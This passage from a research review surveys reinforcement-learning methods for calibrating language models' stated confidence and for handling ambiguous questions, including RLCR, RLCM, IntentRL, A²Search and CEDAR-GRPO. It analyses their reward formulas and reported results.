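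The experiment is limited because the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training, and the researchers switched them off only for the test. Writing them may have helped the model learn to judge its answers, even if it could later do so without them. All four versions also kept the reasoning before the answer, so the comparison tests only the text after the answer, which can affect the confidence score but not the answer.

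Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information by training classifiers of three sizes to predict whether an answer was correct. Some classifiers received RLCR outputs with the confidence score removed, and others received outputs from the correctness-only model, which contained no analysis. The smaller classifiers did better with the analyses, but at 7 billion parameters there was little difference. MIT News concludes that the analysis contains "real information, not just decoration", but the result for the largest classifier suggests that a capable model can get much the same information from the solution.

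The wording of the analysis also seems to have little effect on the confidence score. When the researchers sampled several analyses of the same answer, the confidence scores were usually close together, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

Guo and colleagues studied how this kind of training changes a model internally. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions, using the same reward as RLCR, which gives 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

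They then compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each token. These had changed most for the digits of the confidence score and little for the reasoning tokens. They also tried replacing the model's hidden state at a single position, which had almost no effect at the confidence digits and more at random points in the reasoning. They call this evidence suggestive. It fits the idea that the model gathers information about its reliability while it reasons, and that training mainly teaches it to report that information as a number. If so, training could make the stated confidence far more accurate while leaving the trace, including its hedges, much the same.

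### When the incentive doesn't work

The theorem describes the behaviour that earns the highest reward, but a model may not learn that behaviour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar questions can leave a model poorly calibrated.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a reward like RLCR's failed to calibrate Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. The researchers trained the model on TriviaQA and sampled 32 responses to each question. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning of the same model achieved an expected calibration error of 0.031. The researchers had done little tuning of the RL runs, so better settings might have worked.

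A likely cause, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues, is that GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that appear in the model's sampled responses. If every response to a question gives a confidence of 0.9, training can't reinforce a better-calibrated 0.4, even though it would receive a higher reward.

Studies also differ on how widely RLCR's confidence scores are spread. Damani and colleagues found that the scores covered the whole scale. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on maths problems most of them were clustered at high values and hardly any were very low. In the 2026 comparison, RLCR had the best ECE on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones.

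The size of the benefit depended on the model, even in Damani and colleagues' own work. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only RL. The newer Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with correctness-only RL.

### Better calibration with fewer hedges

A model can also become better calibrated without stating any confidence. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, read confidence from hidden states with a probe. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

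1. It cuts a reasoning trace off at several points and makes the model answer four times from each.
2. The share of correct answers shows how promising the reasoning is at that point. The probe learns to predict this share from the model's hidden state.
3. The method splits the points into those where at least half of the answers are correct and those where fewer are. The margin is the probe's average confidence in the first group minus its average confidence in the second.
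4. The model receives 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a tenth of the margin.

If the probe gives 0.8 at a promising point and 0.3 and 0.5 at two unpromising ones, the margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and a correct final answer gets a reward of 1.04. The reward favours traces in which the probe separates good reasoning from bad, but it doesn't require the confidence to equal any particular probability.

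Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths and tested it on five maths benchmarks:

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 54.3% | 0.101 |
| Correctness-only RL | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 61.0% | 0.189 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 |

RLCM kept nearly all of the accuracy that correctness-only RL had gained and avoided the rise in ECE. Its ECE was only slightly better than the original model's. The improvement was larger on AIME 2025, where ECE was 0.123 for RLCM, 0.155 for the original model and 0.195 after correctness-only RL.

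RLCR did worse than correctness-only RL here, the opposite of what Damani and colleagues found. But this table compares RLCR's stated confidence with confidence that a probe reads from the correctness-only model's hidden states, and a probe can find information that a model doesn't put into words. The low score is evidence against RLCR's stated confidence on hard maths, but it doesn't show that correctness-only RL would have produced better stated confidence.

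The researchers counted phrases from a set list in the models' traces on AIME 2025. Although calibration had improved, RLCM's traces contained fewer hedges such as "perhaps" and fewer admissions such as "I'm not sure" than those of the original or the correctness-only model. Self-corrections such as "wait" were about as common as before.

Shorter traces may explain much of the drop in hedges, because RLCM's traces largely kept the original model's per-token frequencies for all three kinds of phrase. The list also includes words such as "around" and "approximately", which often don't express doubt in a maths solution. Still, neither count shows an increase in hedging, so a model evidently doesn't have to hedge more for its confidence to become more accurate.

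### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state one confidence for its answer and another for its reasoning. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty. If the answer is correct, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

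They trained two Qwen models on maths and tested them on six maths benchmarks and six sets of other questions. ECE improved in both:

| Model | Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness-only RL | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
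| Qwen3-8B | Correctness-only RL | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

These results also confirm that RLCR can greatly reduce overconfidence in stated scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC brought overall confidence closer to the model's accuracy, but the model was still hardly better than chance at recognising which answers were wrong. Its AUROC on the other tasks was 0.54 under both RL-ARC and RLCR. Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 under RL-ARC and 0.66 under RLCR.

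The extra penalty can lower a model's confidence even if its judgement hasn't improved. When both parts of the penalty are active, the model no longer earns the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. With both weights set to 1, for example, it earns the most by stating about 48% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct. Lowering confidence this way is useful when a model is overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

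Lee and Lee also tested the two parts of the penalty separately. On other tasks, the part for wrong answers alone lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.15. The part for correct answers raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but ECE was 0.21. They used a judge model to assess the reasoning and report that confidence in the reasoning also became better calibrated, though they acknowledge that the judge makes errors.

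### Training a marker of doubt inside the trace

Guo and colleagues trained their other model to write an "uncertain" marker at doubtful steps, so that a search system could supply evidence before the model settled on an answer. The rewards were:

| Final answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

The model loses up to 2 further points if it uses the marker more than twice, which discourages it from marking every step.

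If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The two are equal at p = 4/7, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when p is below about 57%.

The rewards therefore influence how often the marker appears. An earlier version gave a reward of only 1 for a correct answer with the marker and −1 for a wrong answer without it, which made the marker worthwhile only when the chance of a correct answer was below 20%. The model trained with that version used the marker in 40.0% of its responses, compared with 57.5% for the final version. A change in how often such markers appear may thus reflect a change in the rewards, with no change in how uncertain the model is.

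The marker predicted errors. On six sets of factual questions, it appeared in about 82% of the trained model's wrong answers and 36% of its correct ones. The untrained model, given the same instructions, used it in about 46% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones. Training thus helped the model flag many more of its mistakes, but the model also flagged more correct answers. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though part of this gain probably came from formatting, because the share of responses with a clear final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%.

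The first marker could appear anywhere in a response and was not concentrated at the end, so it is more useful than a final score for deciding when to look something up. When Guo and colleagues used the marker and a probe to trigger searches, the model answered 40.9% of questions exactly right, compared with 28.4% when it searched for every question. But using the stated confidence score as the trigger did just as well, at 41.6%, with fewer searches.

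### Missing facts and open readings

Training with the marker mostly makes the model flag factual errors it would otherwise have made silently. Guo and colleagues write that the training "does not mainly resolve ambiguity".

The HotpotQA experiment has a similar limit. Its questions became hard because a paragraph that would have settled the answer was missing. More information about films wouldn't resolve the ambiguous request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, so success on HotpotQA doesn't establish that a model would recognise that kind of uncertainty.

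The alternatives in RLCR's HotpotQA analyses do not show that the reward produced them, because the prompt included instructions to point out ambiguities and mention approaches that might lead to a different answer.

For maths, Damani and colleagues used a shorter prompt without those instructions, but the model still described two readings of a problem in one published analysis. The problem was to find how many different films five friends saw, given that they watched some of them together. The model answered 71 instead of the correct 63. It gave a confidence of 0.6, citing possible ambiguity in the phrase "Every other movie they watched was different", but its actual mistake was failing to subtract eight repeat viewings.

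RLCR has no term that would correct such an explanation or reward a better one. If one query for the film request matches the reference half the time, stating 0.5 confidence gives an expected reward of 0.25 whether or not the model first explains both readings. The same 0.5 could also come from a model that understood the request perfectly but was unsure how to write the query.

Sampling several responses can recover some of the missing information. On HotpotQA, the confidences that the RLCR model gave to different answers to the same question added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar tasks the total was often higher, so the model gave too much confidence to contradictory answers. Even a correct total would show only how the model divides its confidence among answers, not among readings, because two readings can lead to the same answer. To reward a model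 for giving an answer to each reading, researchers have to score the whole set of answers, as Puri and colleagues do.

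## Does reinforcement learning on ambiguous questions teach models to give several readings?

Reinforcement learning can teach a small model to give several valid answers to an ambiguous question and to state the reading behind each one. Models have been slower to learn which questions need more than one answer, and trained models often give several answers even to clear questions. The rewards researchers have tried score only the answers, so they don't directly reward a model for considering several readings in its trace.

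### A reward for covering every answer

Saparina and Lapata call their method IntentRL. They used it to train Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model without a separate thinking mode, in five steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to look for different ways of understanding the question, write out its analysis, and then list up to five readings with an answer to each. If the question is clear, the model should give one reading and one answer.
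2. The model writes 16 responses to each question.
3. An algorithm pairs the model's answers with the reference answers so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For database requests, similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For questions about a passage of text, it depends on how many words the two answers share.
4. If the question has several reference answers, the reward is recall, which is the total similarity divided by the number of reference answers. If it has only one, the reward is precision, which is the similarity divided by the number of answers the model gave.
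5. A variant of GRPO reinforces the responses that score above the group's average.

The wording of the readings doesn't affect the reward. This makes training data easier to collect, because annotators who disagree about a question supply several valid answers and don't have to explain how they each understood it.

The table shows these rewards for the request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. A and B are the queries for its two readings. The last column shows the rewards for a clear request whose only valid answer is A.

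| Answers given | A and B both valid | Only A valid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and three wrong queries | 1.0 | 0.2 |

When a question has two valid answers, a list of five guesses that includes both gets the same reward as a list of only those two. An extra guess on an ambiguous question can raise the reward but can't lower it, so the incentive to keep the list short comes only from the clear questions.

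Now suppose the model can't tell which kind of question it is answering. If p is the chance that both answers are valid, giving A alone has an expected reward of 1 − 0.5p, and giving both has one of 0.5 + 0.5p. Giving both is better when p is above one half.

The mix of training questions therefore matters a lot. Only 11% of the training questions in Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about text passages, are ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. With that mix, a model that couldn't recognise ambiguity would get an average reward of 0.875 by always giving both answers, and 0.625 by always giving one.

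### How much coverage improves

Saparina and Lapata tested the method on Abg-CoQA and on Ambrosia, a set of database requests that includes the one about films. Full coverage here is measured on the ambiguous questions and requires every reference answer. The prompted models received the same instructions as IntentRL but no training.

| Model | Abg-CoQA, full coverage | Abg-CoQA, precision on clear questions | Ambrosia, full coverage | Ambrosia, precision on clear questions |
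|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, prompted | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, prompted | 31.7% | 44.6% | 3.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, prompted | 45.5% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking, prompted | 50.4% | 47.2% | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, IntentRL | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

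Part of the rise from 3.8% to 74.1% on Ambrosia has nothing to do with ambiguity. The model answered only 22.0% of the clear requests correctly before training and 88.7% afterward, so it had also learned to write the kind of query that the dataset expects. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers, teaches that skill too. It reached a full coverage of 58.8%, or 66.4% when the model wrote only queries, without the readings. IntentRL scored about eight percentage points higher than the queries-only version.

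A third dataset, AmbiQT, provides better evidence that the model learned something general. It contains ambiguous requests about real-world databases, and none of the models were trained on it. IntentRL's full coverage was 49.1%, compared with 9.1% for supervised fine-tuning, 9.3% for the untrained model, and 38.2% for the prompted 235-billion-parameter Instruct model. Some kinds of ambiguity appear in both Ambrosia and AmbiQT, such as requests that could refer to more than one column, so AmbiQT tests generalization to new databases more than to new kinds of ambiguity.

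The "Thinking" models write long traces before they answer, but this didn't reliably help them find more readings. They had higher full coverage than the matching Instruct model in only one of four comparisons in the table. Extra thinking helped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a little, as its score on Ambrosia rose from 8.4% at low reasoning effort to 16.0% at high effort.

The required format explains some of the Thinking models' weakness. When Saparina and Lapata asked for answers without readings, the larger Thinking model had 55.3% full coverage on Abg-CoQA and 51.5% precision on clear questions. IntentRL therefore has a fairly small lead over that model in coverage on that dataset, and its precision is lower.

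Sampling the untrained 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly was no substitute for training. When the prompt didn't mention ambiguity, the model kept giving the same reading, and ten attempts at each question produced every valid answer for 18.7% of ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA and for none in Ambrosia.

A model could also ask the user what they meant. Saparina and Lapata tested this by having a larger model play the user and give every plausible reply to a clarifying question. Even when IntentRL wrote both the question and the final answers, full coverage was 55.3% on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% on Ambrosia, lower than when it answered every reading directly. The clarifying question was sometimes about the wrong thing, and the simulated user sometimes left out a plausible reply. The comparison doesn't show which approach real users would prefer.

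### Extra answers to clear questions

IntentRL's precision on clear questions in Abg-CoQA was 40.7%, about the same as before training. A model would score roughly that if it usually gave the right answer and added one or two wrong ones. Training raised the share of clear questions for which the model's list included the right answer from 77.7% to 90.9%, but it did not reduce the extra wrong answers.

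Saparina and Lapata argue that offering too many plausible readings is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. This is reasonable when the user can quickly pick the one they meant. But if a model also lists several readings for clear questions, users can't tell from a list that their question was ambiguous. On Abg-CoQA, most of the answers to clear questions are also wrong.

The model evidently learned how many answers to give partly from how often several were correct in training. Training without the repeated ambiguous questions doubled precision on clear questions in Abg-CoQA to 82.1%, but reduced full coverage of the ambiguous ones to 15.5%. On Ambrosia, precision rose only from 74.7% to 81.7%, while full coverage fell to 9.2%.

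On Ambrosia, high coverage came with fewer extra answers. Its rewards are more exact because running a query shows whether it returns the right rows, while two answers about a passage can share words but mean different things. The two datasets also differ in subject and kinds of ambiguity, so the reward may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Do the readings come from the trace?

To check the stated readings, Saparina and Lapata took 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset and asked three people whether each reading supported the answer paired with it. They said yes in 90.0% of judgements for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia, and all three agreed on more than 80% of the pairs. Kappa was below 0.3 on both datasets, but this is less worrying here because chance agreement is very high when nearly every judgement is positive.

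The check shows that the readings usually fit their answers, but not that they are natural ways to understand the question or that the model thought of a reading before it found the answer.

Two published traces raise doubts about both points. In one, the model is given a passage about the history of Silesia. After a question about when Bohemia ruled the region, the user asks "What other state ruled it?" The model goes through the states in the passage repeatedly and then gives five answers, the maximum, each with a reading such as "the state that ruled Silesia before Bohemia". The model seems to have collected possible answers from the passage and then written a reading to fit each one.

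In the other trace, for the film request, the model writes that the budget "applies to both" genres. It considers whether the user wants films in either genre or only films in both, and what "in one table" might mean, but it never suggests that the budget might apply only to thrillers.

Two of the five queries in its output still match that reading, because they lack parentheses. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so they select every horror film as well as the thrillers that cost 20 million. The readings written beside these two queries only reword the request.

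Saparina and Lapata say the model identified the ambiguity, but it more likely wrote a careless query. The recall reward is the same in both cases, and this response would probably receive the maximum.

In a broader comparison of traces, Saparina and Lapata found that the Thinking models often kept to one reading of questions about passages, while IntentRL wrote shorter traces and considered alternatives before answering. But the researchers prompted the model to consider alternatives, so their presence in its traces doesn't show what it learned from the reward.

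Writing an analysis seems to help. When the untrained model gave answers without readings, its full coverage on Abg-CoQA was 35.8% with an analysis and 14.6% without one. Stating the readings in the final output matters much less. A version of IntentRL that gave only answers had full coverage of 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia, close to the results with readings.

### Three answers to every question

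In Multi-Answer RL, Puri and colleagues instruct a model to reason about several possibilities in one trace and then give three different answers. The model earns one point for each correct answer. In a calibrated version, which extends RLCR to sets of answers, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and they subtract the multi-answer Brier score from its reward.

Qwen3-8B was trained on three tasks. The first was medical diagnosis, where the model had to name conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The second used questions from HotpotQA, with one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question removed. The third was writing short programs.

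The table compares the version without confidences to a single-answer model trained by correctness-only RL, which attempted each question three separate times. The table treats Puri and colleagues' coverage measure as the average number of correct answers in a set.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | Top answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
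| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Incomplete questions | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Incomplete questions | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programs | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programs | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Multi-Answer RL found more correct answers on every task. It also used far fewer tokens because the model didn't have to repeat its reasoning for each attempt. The prompt alone accounts for some of the gain. When the researchers asked the single-answer model for three answers at once, it gave 0.67 correct diagnoses per set and 0.23 correct answers per incomplete question. The prompt didn't help on programs.

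On diagnosis, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42, and from 0.55 to 0.43 for the calibrated versions. One possible cause is that the reward without confidences counts correct answers in any order, so the model gains nothing by putting its best answer first. Asking for a list may be enough to cause the drop by itself, because the single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 0.42 when it had to give three diagnoses.

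The model sometimes gave several answers based on the same idea. In one published example, it had to write a function that checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three programs convert the numbers to text and compare their lengths, with slightly different intermediate steps. The researchers' measure counts these two as distinct because their code is structured differently.

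The calibrated version reduced set-level expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to 0.02 on diagnosis and from 0.44 to 0.26 on programs, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on incomplete questions.

Puri and colleagues attribute the poor result on incomplete questions to the model making its three confidences add up to 1. The three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so the total should usually have been far below 1. The reward favours lower confidence in such cases, but the model didn't express low confidence often enough during training to learn this. Its confidence in its top answer was also much worse calibrated than that of a model trained with RLCR to give one answer (an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.13).

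The conference version of the paper, *Escaping the Mode*, describes the model's output as a distribution over answers. On incomplete questions, that distribution leaves too little probability that all three answers are wrong.

The main limitation for ambiguous questions is that each model has to give the same number of answers to every question, so it can't learn which questions need more than one. The researchers also trained models to give two, four or five answers, and larger sets contained more correct diagnoses, but those numbers were fixed too. The answers also don't have to come from different readings, since three diagnoses or three programs can all be based on the same reading.

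### Finding ambiguous questions without annotators

Most question-answering datasets list one correct answer per question, even when others would be just as good. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, found many of the missing answers automatically. They started with 49,938 questions and used models that search Wikipedia before answering:

1. Five search models attempted each question 16 times, which produced almost four million attempts.
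2. The researchers removed answers that matched the reference. They also removed all of a model's attempts at a question if none of them matched, since that model probably couldn't answer it. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained.
3. Four other models judged whether the retrieved text supported each answer. An answer passed if at least three of them said that it did, which left 19,529 attempts.
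4. Another model grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5".

This process found alternative answers for 19% of the questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the answers that had passed and agreed that 96% were valid. Accepting answers with only two votes would have kept nearly twice as many attempts, but agreement would have fallen to 79%.

Many of the alternatives differ only in how specific the answer is, so they aren't really different readings. One question asks where a sultan died, and both Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople are acceptable answers. Another asks what testosterone is derived from, and the answer could be cholesterol or a compound formed later in the same chemical process.

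Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to search and answer, with a reward based on answer-level F1. This measure combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A response in the wrong format earns zero, even if it contains a correct answer. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1) if at least one answer is correct and 0.1 if none is. With two valid answers, giving one of them earns 0.87, giving both earns 1, and giving both along with three wrong ones earns 0.83. Extra wrong guesses therefore lower the reward on ambiguous questions, which they don't do under IntentRL.

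This reward can still favour listing several answers to a clear question. Suppose only one answer is valid, and the model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right and its second-best a 30% chance. The expected reward is 0.55 for giving only the best guess and 0.71 for giving both. IntentRL's precision reward would favour the single guess, by 0.5 to 0.4. A model trained with A²Search may therefore give two answers because the question is ambiguous, or because it doesn't know which answer is right.

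The weight, set to 0.4, also affects how many answers the model gives. With a weight of 0.8, the model gave close to one answer per question throughout training. With 0.2, it gave longer and longer lists of answers as training continued.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% F1 on four test sets of questions that require several facts. A model trained on the same questions with only the original reference answers scored 44.4%, or 46.0% with three attempts. But these test sets list one answer per question, so a second answer can raise the score only when it matches that reference and the first one doesn't. The improvement may come partly from the model giving more than one answer when it is unsure which is right.

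AmbigQA is a fairer test because people have added alternative answers to its questions. The model scored 48.1% without training on AmbigQA, compared with 44.6% for the single-reference model and 47.5% for one trained on AmbigQA. The model still gave only one answer to 77.1% of the questions, although the dataset averages 2.1 valid answers per question.

Zhang and colleagues also used their method to estimate how many questions in the other test sets have alternative answers. The table compares these estimates with how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave more than one answer.

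| Test set | Questions with alternative answers | Questions to which the model gave several answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% | 30.1% |
| PopQA | 14.7% | 25.0% | 52.5% |
| NQ | 12.7% | 25.8% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% | 49.5% |
| 2Wiki | 8.6% | 21.2% | 62.3% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 13.6% | 51.7% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% | 67.8% |

The model gave several answers more often on test sets with more ambiguous questions, which suggests that it responds to ambiguity to some extent. But it did so about twice as often as the estimates of ambiguity would justify. These estimates are probably too low, because they include only alternatives that the search models found.

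Difficulty could also explain why the model gives more answers. MuSiQue is both the most ambiguous set and the one on which the model is least accurate. The reported average implies that the model gave about 11 answers per question on the 7% of MuSiQue questions where it gave more than three, which looks more like guessing than listing readings. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the number of answers to ambiguous and clear questions of equal difficulty.

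### Learning how people disagree

RL can also train a model to predict how people will divide between interpretations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model states a probability for each of the three labels, and its reward is

H × (1 − D).

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. H measures the annotators' disagreement, from 0 when they all chose the same label to 1 when they were evenly divided.

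The researchers compared this with a reward equal to the probability the model gave to the most popular label. All the results come from single training runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Distance from the votes | Accuracy on the most popular label |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Probability of the most popular label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| 1 − D | 0.192 | 73.6% |
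| H × (1 − D) | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the most popular label made the model more accurate but worse at predicting disagreement. The model improved at both when it was rewarded for matching the votes instead. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason towards a single correct answer predict disagreement poorly, but RL doesn't have to cause that problem, since changing only the reward avoided it here.

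Under Wu and colleagues' own formula, multiplying by H should give ambiguous examples almost no extra influence on training, although they say it gives them more. H is the same for every response to an example, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, unless H is zero or very close to it. In that case, the example has little or no influence. The small gain from H could come from dropping examples on which everyone agreed, or from chance.

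The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning, because Wu and colleagues instructed the model during training to write only the probabilities. They later used a different prompt, in which they asked for an explanation and included the question "Are there multiple valid interpretations?" In their main example, 45% of annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, 17% chose neither and 38% saw a contradiction. The untrained model denied that there were several interpretations and gave contradiction a probability of 100%. The trained model described two interpretations and gave probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

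The trained model's numbers are closer to the votes, but they don't match its explanation. The model called the probability of contradiction "high" and then wrote 30%, less than the 50% it gave to "neither". On another sentence pair, about a child on a beach, the untrained model also described several interpretations when asked. These examples are weak support for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that training changed how the model reasons.

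### Answers were rewarded, traces were not

All four methods base the reward on the final output. Some also check the format, but none scores whether the model considered another reading before it answered.

| Method | What the reward scores | Number of answers | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | Recall on ambiguous questions, precision on clear ones | One to five | The prompt asks for an analysis of possible readings |
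| Multi-Answer RL | Number of correct answers and, in one version, the accuracy of their confidences | Always three | The prompt asks for reasoning about several possibilities |
| A²Search | Answer-level F1 and correct format | The model decides | The format requires reasoning and at least one search |
| SHALA-LLM | Match between stated probabilities and annotators' votes | A probability for every label | None during training |

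Training can still change the trace, because GRPO reinforces every token in a successful response. If weighing two readings helps the model find both answers, the reward will make such reasoning more common. But it will equally reinforce a trace that never mentions the second reading, as in the film example, if the right queries follow. Coverage scores therefore can't show whether a model has learned to recognise ambiguity while it reasons. To find out, researchers would need to score the traces separately, under a prompt that doesn't ask for alternatives.

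## Do hedging and alternative hypotheses increase when they are not rewarded?

Hedging and alternative hypotheses both increased in one experiment that rewarded neither, although longer traces or a change of phrasing could explain the extra hedging. Other kinds of training make models hedge less, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding explanations that fit the evidence

Salimi and colleagues' method, CEDAR-GRPO, trains models to infer explanations from incomplete evidence. Its 2,400 problems come from seven datasets. In some, the model chooses between explanations, and in others it supplies a missing fact or the rule behind a set of examples. Each response is scored for correctness (1 or 0), evidence coverage (the share of details explained in the trace) and directionality. The directionality score is 1 if the trace goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts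 with an assumed explanation and then checks it against the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judges coverage and directionality, and the reward is the average of these two scores and a score for correctness. A correct answer whose trace explains two of three details in the right direction gets (1 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.89. Because the three scores count equally, a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and directionality gets 0.67, twice as much as a correct answer that scores zero on both.

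Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 other tasks, including medical questions, murder mysteries and debugging. CEDAR-GRPO improved every model on every task. The average gain was 7.4 percentage points over the untrained models and 2.7 points over correctness-only RL. The largest gain over an untrained model was 30.8 points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on murder mysteries, where correctness-only RL gained 30.0 points.

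The choice of training problems seems to have mattered more than the extra rewards. Correctness-only RL on the abductive problems, which ask for an explanation, raised average accuracy by 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The same training on an equally large mixture of maths, logic, common-sense and fact-checking problems lowered it by 0.8 and 1.7 points. Salimi and colleagues did not try the extra rewards on that mixture, so it isn't clear whether those rewards would help there.

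### More hedges, but of what kind?

The trace analysis covers only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the judge model's average counts per trace across ten of the test tasks. None of these counts was part of the reward.

| Behaviour | Before training | Correctness-only RL | CEDAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring distinct explanations (branchiness) | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Uncertainty markers | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
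| Ruling out an alternative for a reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Backtracking | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Appeals to what is generally likely | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Salimi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to acknowledge uncertainty while evaluating alternatives, "rather than simply generating verbose filler". If so, hedging should have risen most on the tasks where the model explored more explanations. Their results for individual tasks don't show this:

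| Task | Markers, correctness-only RL | Markers, CEDAR-GRPO | Branchiness, correctness-only RL | Branchiness, CEDAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Whether new evidence strengthens a conclusion | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Tracking objects in a story | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Explaining two observations | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Across all ten tasks, the correlation between the two increases is −0.05. Hedging rose most on the object-tracking task, which the researchers included as a control because it doesn't require inferring an explanation.

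The trained model also did not hedge more on the tasks it found harder. It used 1.5 hedging markers per trace when judging new evidence, where it was right 88% of the time, and 1.1 on medical questions, where it was right 40% of the time. This comparison is only a rough check because the tasks differ in many other ways, but Salimi and colleagues report no measure of calibration that could answer the question.

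Trace length could also explain the increase, since these are counts per trace. CEDAR-GRPO's traces contain 49% more uncertainty markers than those from correctness-only RL, but rewarding a model for explaining every detail probably makes its traces longer. Longer traces would tend to raise all five counts, and all five rose here.

Phrasing is another possible cause. A model that reasons from evidence to explanation naturally writes "this suggests", which is on the judge's list of uncertainty markers. The instructions for scoring directionality give "it suggests" as an example of reasoning in the right direction. Rewarding that direction could increase the count of uncertainty markers without making the model more uncertain.

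The rise in eliminations is better evidence of a change in reasoning. Compared with correctness-only RL, eliminations increased on nine tasks and stayed the same on the tenth. The directionality reward discourages one common form of elimination, "if this were true, we would see that", so the judge's criteria alone don't explain the increase. However, the prompt for at least one training dataset included an instruction to evaluate both choices, although doing so earned no direct reward.

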